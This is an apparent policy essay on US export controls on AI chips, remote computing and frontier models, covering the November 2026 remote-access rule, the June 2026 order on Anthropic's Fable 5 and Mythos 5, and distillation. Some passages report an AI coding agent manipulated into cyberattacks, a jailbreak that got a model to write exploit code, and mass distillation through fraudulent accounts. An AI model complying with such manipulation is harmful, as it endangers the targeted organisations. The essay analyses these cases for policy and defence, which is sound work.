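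The best-known case is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed that they are conducting a criminal investigation. Press reports say Megaspeed bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips and once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre space in Malaysia. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to the company. ChinaTalk reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him under pressure from President Trump.

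Only the existence of the investigation has been confirmed. The purchases are reported and the espionage is alleged, but neither would show that any chips reached China. If each chip cost $30,000 to $40,000, including its share of the server, $7.5 billion would have bought roughly 190,000 to 250,000 chips. On those assumptions, Megaspeed could have diverted at most that many, and it may have diverted none. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers used them over the internet, the case would concern remote access, which the industry widely believed to be lawful.

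### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the remote access rule on 15 November 2026 and filed its text for public inspection the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Some early reports give other dates because they confuse these steps. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale sees this unusual remark as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

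The central provision is an end-use control. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give restricted parties access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. BIS defines the restricted parties by headquarters and ultimate parent, as it does for chip sales.

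If a data-centre company in Japan orders 5,000 H100s, the seller has to ask who will use them. Jones Day notes that "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller with suspicions is not protected by avoiding the question. If the answers are satisfactory, the seller can ship without a licence, but it must warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one.

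A year later, the Japanese company rents 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese games studio. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within Japan, so the company now needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. The same would apply to a company that had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The company also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made goods with a small share of American content. The rules still cover an American chip inside a Japanese server, according to Morrison Foerster.

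The Chinese studio might instead go through a reseller in Singapore, or pay a Korean developer to train a model for it on the Japanese chips. BIS also covers indirect access, so the seller and the company renting out the computing must find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers' customers, and keep records of the answers.

Law firms differ on what happens when a data centre refuses to answer. WilmerHale says the exporter is presumed to know of a violation. The National Law Review and Jones Day describe a refusal as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before going ahead. The difference is small in practice, since a seller that ships without an answer takes the risk on either reading. The presumption is important because the seller wants the order and the data centre wants the tenant, so neither has much commercial reason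 to look closely.

BIS adds up the access at "linked data centres", sites that share resources and workloads as one system, to stop operators from splitting a large rental between buildings. If two linked sites in Tokyo and Osaka each rented 500 H100s to Chinese customers, they would together exceed the limit.

Data centres that already served restricted parties above the limit received 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS decides case by case, and according to ChinaTalk, it has not said which factors it will weigh and expects only about a hundred more applications a year. It may be expecting most data centres to drop their Chinese tenants rather than apply.

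A separate BIS rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for certain approved entities. The Commerce Department can add further countries, and will probably need to, since smugglers blocked in one country can try an unlisted neighbour.

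The American exemption does not apply to the control on rentals. An American cloud company can bring chips into Indonesia without a licence, but it needs one to rent a Chinese customer chips totalling more than 12 million TPP. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but cancelled the deal in early November after American officials raised concerns.

BIS exempted computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos to show a user, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose, and the exemption does not cover anything that generates new content.

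The same document's tighter checks at foundries and packaging firms affect chips that Chinese companies design themselves. ChinaTalk cites a *Financial Times* report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. The checks also affect friendlier countries. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can no longer qualify for "authorised" status and will face disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

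### What 12 million TPP can do

The limit of about 758 H100s is equivalent to about 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which fit in three racks. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster at the limit needs roughly one megawatt before cooling. Megaspeed reportedly planned for 68 times as much power.

If training again achieves 40 per cent of an H100's peak of 990 trillion operations per second, 758 of them perform the following number of operations in a year of 31.5 million seconds:

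758 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.5 × 10^6 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24

That is close to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights. A developer at the limit would need more than ten years to reach that older threshold. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, 43 times the limit. Training with 8-bit numbers can double the speed, but most of the gap would remain.

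The older threshold counted all the operations in a training run, while the new one limits how much computing power a customer can use at any moment. The gap between them is too large to explain by the difference in units. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that computing power at this level can be used for "training or running" advanced models. This is doubtful for training, because a year's work at the limit yields a model of about the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

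The limit makes more sense as a control on running models. Kimi K3 needs 35 H100s per copy, so 758 H100s could hold up to 21 copies. A low limit also makes it harder to get around the rule by splitting chips up, because a company that wanted 32,500 chips would have to spread them over 43 unconnected sites.

The margin burdens ordinary businesses. A Chinese carmaker that rents 800 H100s in Frankfurt to train its driving software poses little of the danger BIS describes, but its cloud provider needs a licence. The burden will grow if BIS keeps the threshold at 12 million TPP, because each new generation of chips takes fewer chips to reach it.

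ChinaTalk used a model to estimate how long the rule would delay China in reaching a given level of computing power, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. For every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing that the rule stops, the delay at the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month. The six months in the article's title therefore corresponds to a rule that stops somewhat more than half of the rentals. The share of rentals the rule will stop is the largest unknown in the model and accounts for about half the spread in its results.

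A delay in China's computing power causes a smaller delay in what its models can do. The Institute for Progress estimates that the US has about sixteen times China's training capacity, yet it finds the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind, partly because of distillation. ChinaTalk also expects distillation to make the gap in capability narrower than the gap in computing. It adds that even a copied model needs chips to serve its users, so the low limit helps there.

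### Hard cases

Data centres in the United States are the largest gap. The BIS control covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so sending a chip from Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia doesn't trigger it. ChinaTalk concludes that a Chinese company renting there is not covered, and expects BIS to clarify the point. American officials can obtain a Virginia data centre's records and cut off a customer quickly, but if the customer is training a model, this only helps if they find out before training finishes. Until the gap is closed, the rule may simply move some Chinese customers from Johor to Virginia.

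Splitting a rental between sites is more practical for inference than for large training runs. Suppose ten unrelated companies each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese developer in ten unconnected buildings. None of them exceeds the limit, although the developer has 7,000 chips. The developer would struggle to use them for a single large training run, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the links between ordinary sites are slow. It could easily use them for inference, since the chips in each building can answer queries independently. If the developer connected the sites itself, they might count as linked, but none of the companies would necessarily know about the others.

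Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might count them together, and whether to keep the computing for Chinese customers separate. An operator could separate it to make compliance easier to prove or to keep each site below the limit, and an inspector would find it hard to tell which.

A spun-off subsidiary may fall outside the definition of the restricted party. Suppose a Chinese group sells its Singapore research unit to local investors and keeps a 30 per cent stake. The unit is headquartered in Singapore and no longer has a Chinese ultimate parent, so on the wording in BIS's summary its rentals need no licence. Data centres would still find the Chinese stake in their customer checks, because BIS tells them to look for direct and indirect ownership.

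Jones Day reads the rule more broadly, as covering companies that anyone in a D:5 country owns or controls, which might include the unit if the stake gave the group control. BIS has two other ways to restrict the unit. If the unit trains models for its former parent, the computing is still "for" a restricted party. BIS can also notify a supplier that specified items need a licence for a particular customer. Both depend on somebody noticing, and a computing provider acting in good faith that finds a 30 per cent Chinese stake must still decide for itself what that stake means under the rule.

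The exemption for recommender systems is hard to verify because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk. The share of this customer's computing used to rank videos is not public. If BIS accepts a tenant's own description of its work, the exemption could cover a large part of the trade that the rule is meant to stop.

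### Legal authority and earlier rentals

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over goods, software and technology, but renting out a chip is a service. BIS covers rentals through its own regulations, which define an in-country transfer to include any change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. Under that definition, a company that rents a chip to a new Chinese customer has transferred it, even if the chip stays in the same place.

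The argument is strongest for new sales, because BIS is regulating an ordinary export when a seller knows that a chip is going to a prohibited use. It is weaker for a company that already owns the chip and rents out access to it, since BIS spent almost eighteen years telling companies that computing services were outside its rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to technologies accessed through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS apparently thought it needed the change. The bill attracted some support from both parties but has not become law. If the outgoing Congress does not pass it, supporters will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

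The legal status of existing rentals is the least clear. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not say which prohibition a data centre would break by continuing them after the 90 days. The threatened penalty partly avoids this problem, because BIS can refuse future chips to a data centre whether or not the old rentals were unlawful. Companies need the next generation of chips to stay in business, so they have a strong reason to comply with a rule they might defeat in court.

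BIS also claimed that some earlier rentals had broken the law. It said the 2023 requirement applied when a restricted company bought the chips, or when it was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing. BIS told companies in violation to disclose their violations voluntarily. The National Law Review mocks the claim as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable.

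BIS's position has some merit. A data centre built for one Chinese tenant is "for" that tenant in any ordinary sense, and the 50 per cent test does not cover most shared facilities. But BIS published the test after companies had signed their leases, and its general guidance had suggested the opposite. A landlord that rented 60 per cent of its capacity to a Chinese company in 2024 could reasonably have believed that this was lawful. It must now either report itself for a violation that may not exist or stay silent and hope that BIS is wrong.

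### Checking customers and checking chips

Enforcement depends mostly on what companies tell each other. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a data centre and a cloud reseller before anyone uses it, and each company can usually see only the next one in line. The reseller may know who pays but not who gave the order. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, has called for stronger checks on the identity and ownership of companies that rent advanced chips, ServerNews reports. These checks cost little compared with the chips and should stop careless violations, but they are less effective against a front company with convincing papers.

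A chip can also provide evidence of its location that does not depend on paperwork. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they are exported, and would require exporters to report suspected diversion. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, there and back, it must be within 200 kilometres of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

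Location checks would help most against diversion. A server can check every chip daily, whereas an inspector can visit a data centre perhaps once a year. The checks also work when a buyer has lied about its ownership, because they test only the chip's location.

The method has limits. A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one may mean only that the network was busy, so officials would still have to investigate. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could reply from a different machine. Chips in a sealed network might not be able to reply at all. Manufacturers also worry that foreign buyers will see any built-in check as a first step towards a remote off switch, and choose other suppliers. A check that reports only a rough distance and cannot disable the chip would partly address this worry, though buyers would have to trust that the chip contained nothing more.

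Location checks do not address remote access, because a chip in Johor that serves a Chinese developer is still at the location declared in its export papers. To find out who uses it, officials need the customer records of the company renting it out and an independent way to test them. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would show whether the declared chips were there and how heavily they were used, but not who was using them.

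## Access to models: services, weights and copying through outputs

A data centre operator that rents out chips seldom knows what its customers compute on them. A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers receives every request, so it can check each one and refuse to answer. The developer loses this control once the weights leave its servers, and loses some of it when a customer collects enough of the model's answers to train another model.

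### What a control can refuse

"Access to a model" can mean four things, and a government or a developer can refuse one of them while allowing the others.

| Access refused | Who can enforce the refusal | What they can withdraw later | Bearing on chip and cloud controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through a service | The developer and the cloud companies that resell its model | All future answers | Supports them: a service gives customers the benefit of chips they may not buy |
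| Possession of closed weights | The developer, by guarding them; a government, by licensing transfers | Updates only, once someone has a copy | Supports them, though whoever holds a copy still needs chips to run it |
| Outputs in bulk | The developer, by watching for unusual use | Future outputs, but none already collected | Supports them: copied ability saves computing power in training |
| Publication of open weights | The developer, or its government before publication | Nothing | If allowed, it undercuts controls on services and leaves those on chips |

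A developer that offers its model as a service can monitor how it is used as well as withdraw access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations and used it for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic did not offer its services in China at the time, so its country limits had failed to keep the group out. But Anthropic could see what the group was doing because the model ran on servers it controlled. No developer could have noticed the activity if the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines.

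Weights are far easier to move than chips. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer the 2.8 terabytes of weights in a model like Kimi K3 in about 37 minutes. Once the weights have been copied, the developer can withhold only later versions.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

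Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The Miami Herald reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

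Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, in confidence, that a particular activity now requires a licence. American export law defines a "foreign person" as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Under the doctrine of "deemed exports", an American company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a British hospital, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers in California.

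Anthropic cut off Americans even though the order did not require it to. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company did so because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. A report from researchers at Amazon, which also resells Anthropic's models, had prompted it. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos's abilities in this way, but cautions that this claim comes from anonymous sources.

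On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for providing Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his new letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The named organisations were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. For four days, some customers could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but Fable 5, the version built for the public, was unavailable to everyone.

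Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It would give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the evaluators. It would tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publishing them. It also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and support for a voluntary industry standard. Neither account mentions a penalty if Anthropic fails to meet its commitments.

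Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but that it also stops more programming requests that are harmless.

### The government's case and the objections to it

The best argument for acting quickly came from Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The government could lift a temporary order later. But if a jailbreak had opened those abilities to the public, it could not have taken back the attack code that users obtained before it acted, and the harm might have been irreversible. The law firm Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*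 (2026) that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis.

The argument depends on what the jailbreak made possible. On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could do the same work. In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the one piece of exploit code.

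These tests come from the company with the most to gain from them. But if the results are accurate, the order blocked one source of an ability that was still available from several others, including a model from a Chinese developer that Commerce has no power to license. The government could still reply that one successful bypass made others more likely. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities, though it expects someone eventually will.

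The company also objected to the procedure. It argued that recalling commercial models over narrow jailbreaks would, if applied to every developer, "essentially halt all new model deployments", since no developer can make a model fully resistant. That prediction is probably too strong, because officials could reserve recalls for more serious cases. The complaint about notice is harder to answer. The Miami Herald cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

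Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked similar questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether other models, including open ones, had the same capability and whether his department had judged them all by the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted.

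OpenAI faced a softer version of the same control. At the White House's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI complied but said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". A request has the advantage that a company can plan for it, but it leaves customers no order to challenge in court.

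### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and BIS's regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia. The second provision names particular countries, but Lutnick used it for a requirement covering every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

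A more basic difficulty is that users of Fable 5 send prompts and get text back, but never receive the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order holds for a foreigner inside the United States only if this exchange counts as a "release" of technology, and that BIS's rules suggest it does not. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. As with rented chips, it had also long advised companies that cloud services fell outside its rules.

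Commerce could answer that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay replies by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet BIS excludes object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that there is no reason to treat a chatbot more strictly because someone might distil its answers. This comparison is persuasive for an ordinary user who asks a few hundred questions, but less so for an organisation that sends millions in order to copy the model.

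Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June over losing access to Fable 5 (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Lutnick lifted the order a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted the court to stop.

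Congress could have provided a firmer legal basis by passing the ENFORCE Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in May 2024. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month, but it did not become law. It would have given the Commerce Department express power to license exports of AI systems that pose serious risks, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks. This would have established that a model can be a controlled item, but would not by itself have settled whether a foreigner who uses the model remotely has received an export. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to fill that gap. An order like the one of June 2026 probably needs both acts to be legally secure.

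### Nationality and a mass service

A seller of 5,000 H100s can spend weeks investigating the buyer because the order is worth well over $100 million. A model provider can't do that for every user. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, many of whom pay little or nothing. An internet address gives a rough location and a payment card gives a billing country, but neither shows citizenship. If 100 million foreigners try to use a service and its nationality check wrongly passes one in a thousand, the provider has made 100,000 unlicensed exports, if each counts as one. A careful company facing penalties for errors on that scale will switch the model off.

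Many users also have no account with the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies build models into their own sales software and coding tools, and that automated agents send requests without anyone typing them. A bank in New York may pass on prompts from staff in Toronto and from a contractor's software in Warsaw, while Anthropic sees one American customer. Only the bank could sort its users by nationality, and it would have to do so in every tool that calls the model.

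Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger. A Chinese group's wholly owned subsidiary in Delaware is not a "foreign person", because it is incorporated in the United States, although its foreign employees are foreign persons. A hospital in Manchester trying to repair its own systems is a foreign person. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users as Commerce intended, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5.

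When the government revised the order, it moved away from restricting access by nationality. The letter of 26 June allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. Such a list works for a service with a few hundred vetted customers. Lutnick lifted the control on the public version after Anthropic changed what the model would do for all users, regardless of nationality. Controls on a mass service seem workable when they apply to requests or whole organisations, but much less so when they depend on each user's nationality.

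### The control on closed weights

Until November 2026, American regulations also controlled model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule listed the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The control did not necessarily cover the architecture or supporting code. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) reports that when BIS published the control in January 2025, it believed no existing model met the criteria. BIS was preparing for models it expected soon.

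The control under 4E091 prevented possession of model weights but did not restrict use of the models. A developer could keep its weights in Virginia and answer questions from Jakarta without a licence. American companies could also store weights in most other countries under a licence exception. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the exception covered firms from the United States and certain allies, but not transfers to arms-embargoed countries. For American companies, the main burden was meeting the security conditions.

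BIS did not enforce any of this. After May 2025, mostly guidance remained, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) summarises. BIS warned that a foreign company that trained a model for a Chinese firm could be added to the Entity List if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The classification, 4E091, stayed in the regulations. The Harvard essay therefore overstates the change when it treats 4E091 as repealed by June 2026, but it is right that the control did not help Commerce, because a control on possessing weights would not have covered people who only sent prompts to Fable 5.

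Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, in the same document that restricted rented computing. 4E091 was the only entry on the control list written for model weights, so the timing of its removal looks odd so soon after the June order.

There is a good case for the deletion. The leading American developers did not want to give their most valuable property to a Chinese competitor, and a licence requirement would not have stopped a thief. The threshold was also a weak measure of danger, because a developer can reach a given ability with fewer training operations as methods improve, or by distilling someone else's model.

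BIS has moved some of the control to the hardware that runs the models, so it can restrict a model service without claiming that a prompt is an export. Jones Day and WilmerHale both read the November rule as covering chips that a permitted customer uses to train or supply models for companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. A Singapore data centre may therefore need a licence if an American developer rents its chips to serve a closed model to Chinese customers and the computing exceeds the 12 million TPP limit.

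Controlling chips is a reasonable substitute for the lost 4E091 if the government fears that Chinese industry will use American-level models on a large scale, since serving millions of people takes many thousands of chips. A hacking group needs far fewer. Kimi K3 fits on 35 H100s, about a twentieth of the number that a restricted party may still rent without anyone needing a licence. One stolen copy on a small cluster could be enough to create the danger that prompted the June order, and limits on computing would hardly affect it.

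Dropping the licence requirement was therefore sensible, but BIS left a gap by also dropping the security conditions for weights stored abroad without replacing them. It could fix this without bringing back worldwide licensing, for instance by requiring secure storage for models that show dangerous abilities in testing. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place such models in 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the control list, once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models were affected.

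### How much distillation copies

Guarding a model's weights does not fully protect the model, because others can copy it through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The public evidence that Chinese developers do this comes mainly from the American companies whose models they are said to copy. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on outputs from OpenAI's models, but it gave no figures. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that such copying was highly likely.

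Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported in the same month that it had found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini models.

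Outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. The companies also have a stake in the subject, because distillation helps explain why cheaper competitors are catching up, and Anthropic has long argued for stricter export controls. Even exact counts would measure only how much text the copiers collected, not how much it improved their models.

The evidence on distillation is mixed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but more careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style while closing little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in the copied data. The researchers concluded that improving the underlying model mattered more than collecting imitation data.

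DeepSeek obtained a stronger result with its own models. Its January 2025 paper introducing the reasoning model R1 describes training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47 per cent. DeepSeek had access to R1's full reasoning, whereas an outside customer may see only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, or none. The two studies also tested different skills. Step-by-step mathematics seems to transfer well when the examples are good and numerous, while broad knowledge depends more on the model being trained.

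The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek seem too few, compared with those 800,000 examples, to account for much of a frontier model, though they could help with a narrow skill. The 13 million attributed to MiniMax are about sixteen times the 800,000 and could plausibly have mattered if most of the answers were usable.

Price doesn't prevent this kind of copying. If answers average 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 16 million answers contain 32 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, a common price for a strong model's output in 2025, they would cost $480,000, about as much as fourteen H100s with their share of the servers. Preventing the copying therefore depends on detecting who is asking and why.

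With Fable 5, Anthropic began to limit answers as well as accounts. Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* reports that the company sends some requests that look like distillation to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a copier who triggers this still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and says this policy has reduced customers' goodwill.

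A government can add little to such monitoring, because only the provider sees the traffic. But it can make copying less useful by restricting the chips a copier needs to train and run the new model.

### Limits that developers set themselves

Developers restricted access by country before any government told them to. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking use of its programming interface from China and other unsupported countries. The block was based on where a request came from, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still be an ordinary customer.

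In September 2025, Anthropic extended its limits to cover ownership. It now refuses to serve any organisation controlled by companies from an unsupported region such as China, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any organisation in which such companies directly or indirectly own more than 50 per cent. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

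Anthropic's rule excludes the Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese group, which the June order would have allowed, but admits the French student in Boston, whom the order would have excluded. It is closer to the November rule on rented computing, which is based on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. Anthropic's rule and the November rule would probably both allow the spun-off research unit in Singapore with a 30 per cent Chinese stake, unless the stake gave its Chinese owner control.

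A company can change its own rules quickly when it discovers a new problem, but it can also relax them when revenue falls. One developer's refusal has little effect if another sells a similar model to the same customer, so voluntary limits work only while all the providers of the strongest models keep to them. A legal minimum would stop providers from competing to serve the excluded customers and keep the strictest company from losing business because of its rules.

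### A service in place of chips

Suppose a restricted company has $35 million to spend on AI. That would buy about 1,000 H100s at $35,000 each, including their share of the servers. The controller refuses the chips but lets the company spend the money on a closed model through a service. At $15 per million tokens, the company can buy about 2.3 trillion tokens of output, which it plans to use evenly over two years. After the first year, the controller withdraws whatever it can.

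| | Service | Own chips |
|---|---|---|
| On the first day | The strongest model the developer offers | Computing power, but no model until the company trains or downloads one |
| During the first year | About 1.2 trillion tokens of output | Up to about 1.2 × 10^25 training operations |
| After withdrawal | Earlier answers and unspent money | The chips, any model trained on them and the ability to train another |

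The service customer is better off than the chip owner at first. A year of training on 1,000 H100s yields a model of roughly GPT-4's scale, while the customer can immediately use a far more capable one through the service. However, the service does not give the customer the means to train models. The customer could save the model's answers for distillation, but it has no chips to do the training. When the controller cuts off access, the customer keeps the software that the model helped to write but can no longer use the model. A chip owner that is cut off loses repairs and perhaps software updates, but it can keep using its machines for years.

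A monitored service gives a restricted party less help in building its own frontier models than a chip sale does. A government worried about cyberattacks may still consider the service riskier. A thousand H100s can't find vulnerabilities by themselves, but a customer can start using a service with weak safeguards to find them the same day, and revoking access won't undo an intrusion.

The strength of a threat to withdraw a model also depends on what else the customer can use. When Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026, they could move to Claude Opus 4.8 or another developer's model within hours. They had to deal with the difference in quality and the trouble of switching, but they lost much less than they would have if every provider had cut them off together.

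## Dependence and chokepoints

Dependence is the harm an actor would suffer over a stated period from losing a supply, even after switching to the best replacement it could find. This harm is greater when the supply takes longer to replace. Anthropic's customers could replace Fable 5 within hours, while a Chinese developer that loses access to advanced chips may need years to replace them.

A company's dependence on a cloud provider can be measured by how much it would lose if the provider cut it off. Suppose a company earns $10 million a month from an AI service and pays a provider $6 million a month for the chips it runs on. If the provider cuts it off, the company needs three months to find other chips, which cost $8 million a month. It loses $4 million a month in profit for three months and $2 million a month after that, or $30 million over a year. A larger company pays the same provider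 $12 million a month but can move at once to a rival that charges 5 per cent more, so it loses $7.2 million over the year. The larger company spends twice as much with the provider but, by this measure, depends on it only about a quarter as much.

The dollar value of trade can therefore be a very poor guide to dependence. The US Geological Survey put American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024 at about $170 million, roughly the price of 4,900 H100s, including their share of the server cost. Yet the need for those imports could force Washington to suspend an export control.

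Market share is a better guide to dependence, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to switch suppliers. Nvidia's dominance matters much less to Google, which designs its own chips, than to a start-up whose software runs only on Nvidia's.

Estimates of dependence also vary with the period they cover. The first company loses $12 million over three months and $30 million over a year. A government trying to prevent an attack next month needs a different estimate from one trying to hold back an industry for a decade.

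### Hirschman, Keohane and Nye, Farrell and Newman

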